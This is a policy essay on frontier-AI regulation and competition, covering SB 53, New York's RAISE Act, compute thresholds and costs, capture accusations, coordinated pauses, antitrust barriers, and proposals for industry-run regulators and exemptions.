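SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers several duties, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees of either kind of developer can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

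Each large developer writes its own safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. Rivals do not vote on the framework, and no official has to approve it before a model is released. But the framework must explain how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". Members of the Frontier Model Forum are well placed to influence those practices, so the industry leaders may have more say over what the law means in practice than one would expect from its text.

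An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law drops the audits and only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Dropping the audits removed what could have been one of the bill's bigger fixed costs.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office and the Attorney General share enforcement against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency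 reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this kind.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more such laws. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passes a similar bill, federal law will displace SB 53, which does not apply where it is preempted. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described the three state laws as governing the most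 powerful models.

### What the thresholds mean in money

A limit of 10^26 operations is hard to picture, but a rough calculation turns it into dollars. Suppose one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, a common chip of 2023 and 2024. If renting it costs $2 an hour, the bill for a training run of N operations is

cost = N / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2.

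| Threshold | Where it applies | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | EU, presumed systemic risk | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 operations | California, frontier model | 69 million | $139 million |

The larger run would take nearly five months on 20,000 of these chips. Newer chips make such a run cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually apply to smaller companies unless governments raise it. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

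Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with those of the American leaders. The published details imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The thresholds spared an efficient newcomer, which is good for competition but leaves a gap if such a model is dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this gap and said smaller companies' models might need another law in future.

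Suppose a law adopted the September accord's four requirements. All costs in this example are invented. A company would pay for ten extra staff at $400,000 each and an outside auditor at $1 million, a total of $5 million a year regardless of its size. If the law followed California in exempting companies with revenue up to $500 million from the heavier duties, a smaller developer would spend perhaps $50,000 on basic reports.

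| Company's annual revenue | With the exemption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 million (0.025% of revenue) | $5 million (0.025%) |
| $20 million | $50,000 (0.25%) | $5 million (25%) |

The exemption cuts the small company's burden, relative to revenue, from 1,000 times the large company's to ten times. A gap remains because even the light duties are a fixed cost. The exemption also means that a company growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on $4.95 million in extra costs, or about 1% of its sales. That might be a nuisance for a slow-growing company, but it would hardly deter one that expects to double in size.

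Good figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for a high-risk AI product, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates are for products such as recruitment software, and the duties on frontier models are different. But the study suggests that paperwork alone can matter to a small company while being trivial for one that can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

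California's penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, whereas a 3% fine under the European Act would be $600 million. Such a company could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although it might worry more about publicity or a lawsuit.

### Who accuses whom of capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The next month, the investor Marc Andreessen warned that some AI executives stood to profit from rules that would create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Two years later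 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in SB 53 to protect start-ups, and that many start-ups were its customers. He was right about the exemption, since a company that wanted to use SB 53 against small rivals would have had little reason to support a clause that spares them the most expensive duties.

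The accusation was more plausible when Altman was asking for licences, although he did say that the rules should not burden small companies. An AI licensing agency could keep newcomers waiting, as Japan's Ministry of Transport did in trucking. A company would need a licence before it could sell anything, whereas under SB 53 it can publish a report on the day it releases a model. None of the arrangements now in force requires a licence to train or release a model.

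Most leading companies have also lobbied against binding American rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted European or federal rules. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

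People and companies in the AI industry also funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the funders of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose heavy state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours safety rules. Most of the leading companies were working against regulation, which is evidence against a joint plan to burden start-ups with it.

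A single company could still gain. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what Anthropic already does adds little to Anthropic's costs, but it could cost more for a large rival that had spent less on safety. The most likely targets of a strategy to raise rivals' costs would be Meta or xAI, rather than a company with $20 million in revenue. But any sensible safety law would raise a careless company's costs, so the cost difference alone does not prove a selfish motive.

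The critics have commercial interests too. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that proposals in California and New York impose complex, costly procedures far beyond those states' borders. Both work for Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI start-ups. LeCun's employer had released many of its models for anyone to download, and limits on such releases would have hurt it.

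Some of the concern about small firms is reasonable. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* warned of a confusing and expensive patchwork of rules and counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country. If ten states each required a different report costing $100,000, a developer with $20 million in revenue would spend $1 million, or 5% of its revenue, on reports. But the bills Thierer counted covered all kinds of AI, and most had not become law. For frontier models, California and New York accept the same framework, so complying in the second state adds much less cost than complying in the first.

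### Developers that release their models

Companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety rules can be hard for these companies to follow because they cannot recall downloaded copies, whereas a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. A strict duty to prevent misuse could therefore favour companies that sell access to closed models.

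SB 53 avoids much of this problem. It does not exempt open-weight developers, but it does not ban them from releasing weights. The security measures in a large developer's framework concern *unreleased* weights. The deadline for reporting a critical incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer does not break the rule if it never learns what a stranger did with a downloaded copy.

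The law is also lenient towards start-ups that adapt someone else's model. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds another 10^24 has used 1% of the computing power needed to reach California's threshold, so it should fall outside the law. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model only if it adds more than about a third of the original computing power.

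The EU AI Act excuses most open-source developers from some documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk. An open-weight company that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations therefore faces the same main safety duties as OpenAI, even if it earns very little. Europe's rules are harder on such a company than California's, though training is likely to cost it more than compliance.

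### How far this is from the codes of 1933

None of these arrangements sets a minimum price, so a little-known developer may sell access to its model for half what OpenAI charges, or give the model away. By contrast, a small steel mill had to file its prices publicly and wait ten days before cutting them. SB 53 does require public reports, whereas under the European Act developers send similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But the Californian reports cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and rivals could learn most of this from the developer's advertising.

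The rules also assign no quotas and do not forbid anyone to build a data centre. A newcomer can train as large a model as it can afford, whereas the steel code barred its members from building new furnaces. The nearest equivalent to an output limit is the Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. Each company judges for itself what is too dangerous, and a stricter judgement would normally cost it sales to rivals. A joint pause by developers, which some have proposed, would change this.

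Leading AI companies also have less control over these laws than U.S. Steel had over the steel code. No company has votes in proportion to its sales, and a committee of rivals cannot fine a start-up or overrule its prices. Leading companies do influence the rules through lobbying, the Frontier Model Forum and their dealings with the White House, but legislatures write the laws, and industry lobbyists work on both sides.

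### The cost of computing power

AI would be a hard industry to enter even if governments repealed every safety rule. At the prices above, one training run at California's threshold costs $139 million before the company pays for staff, data or failed experiments. The hypothetical $5 million in yearly compliance costs brings the total to $144 million. Repealing the safety rules would save a new company about 3.5% of that, while halving the price of computing power would save it about 48%.

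The leaders are also spending far more than newcomers. Rugaber and colleagues report that the biggest technology firms are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. A newcomer buying 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would need $3 billion before paying for a building or electricity. It would also have to compete for researchers with companies that can pay them more, and for customers who may already buy software from Google or Microsoft.

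Start-ups often raise the money by forming partnerships with the companies they might otherwise challenge. In April 2024, Britain's competition authority reported more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. These deals can help a newcomer get chips and customers, but can also give an established company influence over it.

The timing also makes safety rules an unlikely cause of the existing concentration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the leaders in 2023, but Europe's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The rules might still help keep the leaders in place, for example if Congress required audits of every developer and dropped the size exemption. Researchers could detect this by looking for companies that stop just short of a threshold, or for investors who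 turn down new developers because of compliance costs.

California's SB 53 also took a small step towards dealing with the larger barrier by setting up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people access to computing power. If the legislature provided the money, a 14-member group would work out what the cluster would cost, who should run it and who should get to use it. A modest cluster could help university researchers and some start-ups, but it would not let them match companies spending billions.

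## Proposed agreements among AI developers to pause or limit development

Current safety rules let a company train as large a model as it can afford. Several proposals would change that, and some would work only if the leading developers agreed with one another to pause or limit development. An agreement to delay a product restricts output whatever the reason, so these pacts resemble a supervised cartel more than other safety agreements do.

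### The coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
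3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds have been reached.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | US antitrust risk | Developers outside the scheme |
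|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Little | May continue |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | Considerable | May continue |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Some, but easier to defend | May continue |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None | Must pause too |

A pause that is not legally required has the same weakness as a voluntary cartel, because a developer outside it can keep training and take customers from the companies that stopped. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

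In a 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute has since written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up. This is a reasonable safety argument, but it gives leading developers a reason to want fast-growing followers bound as well.

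The effect on a small developer depends on what counts as a "similar" model. If the rule stops only models about as capable as the one that failed, a developer whose models are a year behind can keep developing them and catch up. If it stops every large general-purpose model, a newcomer may have to stop before it has anything to sell, while the leaders go on selling models that have already passed. For example, a start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would use up all its money in a six-month pause unless it could cut its costs. The ban on publishing related research would probably also hurt newcomers most, because they rely more on methods published by others.

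### A ceiling for everyone, or a ban on newcomers

Governments could instead limit the computing power used in a training run. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, proposed an international ban on runs above 10^24 operations. At the rental prices used earlier for the European and Californian thresholds, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would stop many small developers as well as the leaders. A higher ceiling could restrict the leaders without stopping small developers.

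Suppose a leader trains its models with 10^27 operations, at a cost of $1.39 billion, and a follower uses 10^26, at $139 million. A common ceiling of 5×10^26 restrains only the leader, which must halve its next run, while the follower can grow fivefold. If a ban on new frontier developers instead allows only companies that have already exceeded 5×10^26 to do so again, the leader can grow without limit while the follower is held to that ceiling. Officials could also freeze each company at its largest past run, which works like a quota based on past output.

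The table shows each company's largest run after two years if, without any limit, both would triple their computing power every year.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9×10^27 | 9×10^26 | 10 times |
| Common ceiling of 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | None |
| No newcomers above 5×10^26 | 9×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 18 times |
| Freeze at largest past run | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 times |

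The common ceiling helps the follower less than the table suggests, because the leader can keep selling the model it has already trained with 10^27 operations. But training methods also improve, and if the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the follower can match the leader's present model in just over a year, with a run of about 3.2×10^26 operations. The same progress would eventually let developers train dangerous models without exceeding the ceiling. Officials would then have to lower it, and a cut to 5×10^25 operations would restrain the follower too.

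Companies that are behind can have selfish reasons to want a limit on how capable models can be, just as leaders can have selfish reasons to want a ban on newcomers. The 2023 letter in effect proposed a limit at the level of GPT-4, which no other company's public model had matched. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI developer, xAI, a few months later.

Licences could help either large or small developers, depending on how officials grant them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), these would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations. OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, so a small company with a weak model would presumably be exempt from most of them.

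An evaluation that a model must pass before it goes on sale is in effect a licence. The wait for an evaluation could matter more to a newcomer than the test itself. If the evaluators can handle 12 models a year and the leading developers submit 10, all other developers have to share the remaining two places. A deadline for each decision, or places reserved for new developers, would reduce this problem.

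### An industry-run regulator

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were exploring the Finra model.

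Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) had already suggested this approach. It also pointed to an industry-led, federally supervised body that sets standards to prevent electricity blackouts. Companies and civil society groups would write the AI standards together, with government oversight. Their cooperation was not supposed to affect prices, output or the intensity of competition, a condition that a body with the power to order pauses would break.

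An industry-run AI regulator would be the closest modern equivalent of a code authority. Finra treats small firms better than the steel code did. Its board has three seats for small brokers, one for medium-sized ones and three for large ones, and firms of each size elect their own representatives. People from outside the industry also sit on the board. But most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to Finra, and a new one can't start work until Finra approves it, which can take about six months. An AI regulator with the same powers would control entry to the industry.

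Finra also has thousands of members, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google founded a regulator with six members, they would have half the votes even with one vote per company. They might also write the first rules before anyone else joined, as the steelmakers did. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members.

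Experts disagree about how much regulation to delegate. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. Either kind of regulator could harm a newcomer, because its rivals might run an industry body and a political agency might favour companies with better access to the President. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* concluded in July 2026 that a Finra-style body's effectiveness would depend on its design.

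### Who sets the danger test, and who sees the results

Whoever writes the test for whether a model is dangerous can favour some developers without naming them. For example, evaluators might check whether a determined user can get a model to help with a cyberattack despite its developer's safeguards. A closed model may pass because its developer can block suspicious requests, while an equally capable open-weight model will probably fail because users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

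If evaluators instead tested both models without safeguards, the models would get the same result. This would ignore a real difference in risk, though it might seem fairer to open-weight newcomers. So a test that hurts these newcomers does not prove that the leaders rigged it. The test would be easier to trust if independent experts chose it and published their reasons.

Under Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, a third party would run the tests, so no developer could mark its own model or fail a rival's. Companies could still influence the choice of tests and pass marks. An auditor who earned most of its income from three leading developers would also have a reason to please them. That incentive would be weaker if every developer paid a fee into a common fund.

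Test results are commercially valuable. When members of the pact are notified that a rival's model has failed, they learn roughly what it can do and that its release will be late. They can then change their plans, while outsiders may know nothing about the failure. The auditor could reduce this advantage by telling developers only what kind of work to stop, not whose model failed or how.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has already raised a similar concern. In 2026 Anthropic decided its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at finding security flaws to release generally. It gave exclusive access to more than 40 companies so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh points out in ProMarket that Google could secure its products before smaller rivals could secure theirs. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, had access while smaller competitors did not.

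Anthropic had a good reason to keep the model away from attackers, and some very large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, were also missing from the group. But Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. A small security firm would have had little basis for challenging its exclusion.

### Why American law may forbid a pause

American courts normally treat agreements to restrict output as they treat price fixing, condemning them automatically, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements among competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

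A coordinated pause looks like an output restriction because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Lawyers have to argue from older cases about other industries. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily treated as automatically illegal. But it weighed the harms and benefits of a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams cannot compete without some common rules. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests might give AI developers a similar argument, though one far from certain to succeed.

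A court might find an agreement to pause unlawful even if it weighed the benefits against the harm to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. AI developers who argued that racing one another was unsafe would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards them because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies.

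A firm commitment, notices of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to prosecute. A company that pauses alone avoids this problem, but its rivals may overtake it.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead argues that OpenAI could probably stop competing lawfully if it acted alone, but that assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent and could therefore be an illegal agreement. Keeping the promise would also remove one frontier developer from the market. The charter does not define which projects would qualify, so OpenAI would have wide discretion to choose an established ally.

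Federal officials, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and a private plaintiff can claim three times its losses. If an illegal pact cost an excluded start-up $50 million, the start-up could win $150 million. AI companies see the threat of these suits as a deterrent to useful cooperation, but it is also one of the few protections a newcomer has, and a complete exemption would remove it.

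### Review letters, guidance and exemptions

Before starting a joint project, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. Singh notes that the department quickly issued several letters to companies supplying protective equipment and medicines during the Covid-19 pandemic. For an AI project, officials could use the process to limit what the partners share and how long they have exclusive access to a model. But Just Security objects that reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. A favourable letter also does not rule out later enforcement.

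General guidance would cover more companies at once. From 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines that presumed a collaboration was lawful if the partners together held no more than 20% of a market, or if it was a research project that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Both tests ensured that customers had alternatives. A pause by all the leading developers would fail both, because it works only if few comparable projects continue. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

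In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, welcomed it. According to Just Security, several respondents, including the institute and the research organisation RAND, asked for guidance on AI security risks. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

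Officials have been cautious about going further. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking information-sharing rules, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

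AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he is not against all guidance. The companies' two requests could also be consistent, because an agreement could fill the gap until Congress passed a law.

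*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the exemption request a ruse, and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He may be right about sharing test methods, but a binding pause is much harder to fit into current law.

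Some members of Congress favour a limited exemption. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. According to Just Security, the bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, threats to critical infrastructure and a substantial loss of human control over AI. To reduce these risks, companies could share information, assist one another and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The article is favourable to the bill, but the people who wrote it had advised the sponsors on it.

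The bill's supporters have reasons for coordinated delays that do not depend on a future superhuman AI. One is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. If one American company limits access to a new model but another releases a comparable one, Chinese developers can copy the second. Companies might also want to give officials more than 30 days to test a model, but fear losing customers if they alone wait.

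*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Whether to grant an exemption was still unsettled in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not say how many members replied, so the answers are informed opinions rather than a survey.

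Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that any state government could authorise the cooperation, so companies might not need Congress to do so. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that the Sherman Act did not forbid a Californian programme limiting sales of raisins. When private parties carry out such a restriction, later cases require the state to authorise it clearly and supervise it actively.

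That second condition could protect newcomers. In North Carolina, a state board of mostly practising dentists told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no immunity, because its members had a stake in the market and the state did not actively supervise them. A state that let leading AI developers write their own pause rules would therefore have to review their decisions. But supervision by one state would be a poor basis for a national pause if other states disagreed.

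Felstead would prefer Congress to order developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels. Companies that obeyed would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Newcomers would still be at risk, because Congress could ban new developers instead of setting the same limit for all.

### Safeguards for newcomers

The Schiff–Banks bill would require companies to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. They would also need internal controls to stop staff from using shared information for other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, or that was likely to increase the risk even if the companies meant well.

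The "exclusive purpose" test is strict as written. If emails showed that three leading developers had timed a delay partly to hold back a rival, the three would lose their protection. But the rival would first have to discover the agreement and pay for a lawsuit, and a pact with a real safety benefit could harm the rival even if no such emails existed.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay but, as Just Security describes the bill, would not need its approval. The steel directors of 1933 likewise only had to notify the President when they overruled a member's price. Publishing a summary of each notice would let excluded developers object while the department could still act. In an emergency, officials could withhold dangerous technical details but still name the participants and say how long the delay would last.

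Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests changing an existing law on joint research to allow pauses linked to specific safety findings, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. An expiry date would help newcomers because the leading developers would have to justify extending the pause. For example, a pause could end after 90 days unless independent evaluators found that the danger remained. The steel code, by contrast, continued automatically after its 90-day trial.

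The bill would protect small developers that cooperate on security, but it would not oblige the leading developers to invite them. A pact could admit any developer that met published safety conditions, give each member one vote, and send all members the same warnings. But if every member received full details, a careless one might leak how to misuse a model. The auditor could warn every developer that a danger existed and give the details only to those with secure systems.

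Antitrust officials could also attend the meetings as observers. They would need more power than officials had under the steel code, such as the right to publish an objection and to halt any discussion of prices, customers or a named rival's plans.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

These safeguards are based on the idea that newcomers should have a fair chance, but some restriction of entry might be justified if every extra developer adds risk. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. With ten, it is 9.6%. Ordinary industries don't have this problem, since an extra steel mill, for example, might ruin its competitors but could hardly endanger everyone else.

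*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that Felstead cites, models a race to build powerful AI. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team win more than skill does. The danger also increases when teams know more about their rivals' capabilities, which is a reason to be careful with notices of failed tests.

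The calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous, although a careful newcomer that takes business from a reckless leader could reduce the total risk. A national ban also does not stop newcomers abroad. Just Security reports testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that foreign models were only four to six months behind American ones. If American rules cut domestic developers from ten to five while five more started elsewhere, the ban would achieve little.

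Concentrated control of powerful AI is also dangerous in itself. A small group could use it to seize political power, and a mistake shared by two or three companies could affect nearly every user. Officials would have fewer independent experts to consult and would find it harder to punish a company the economy could not do without. The European Union's top antitrust official has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

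In the example, cutting the number of developers from ten to five lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the restriction raised the yearly chance of an equally bad abuse of power by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure either change well, so the calculation cannot show whether the restriction is worthwhile.

A strong case for allowing only five developers would not by itself justify reserving the places for today's five leaders. Officials could grant two-year licences, judge all applicants by the same safety tests, and let a safer newcomer replace the least safe licence holder. Newcomers would still need a way to demonstrate their safety before training a frontier model, perhaps by running smaller models under the same safeguards. The leaders' willingness to accept such a system would be a fair test of whether they wanted fewer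 developers to improve safety or to protect their own positions.
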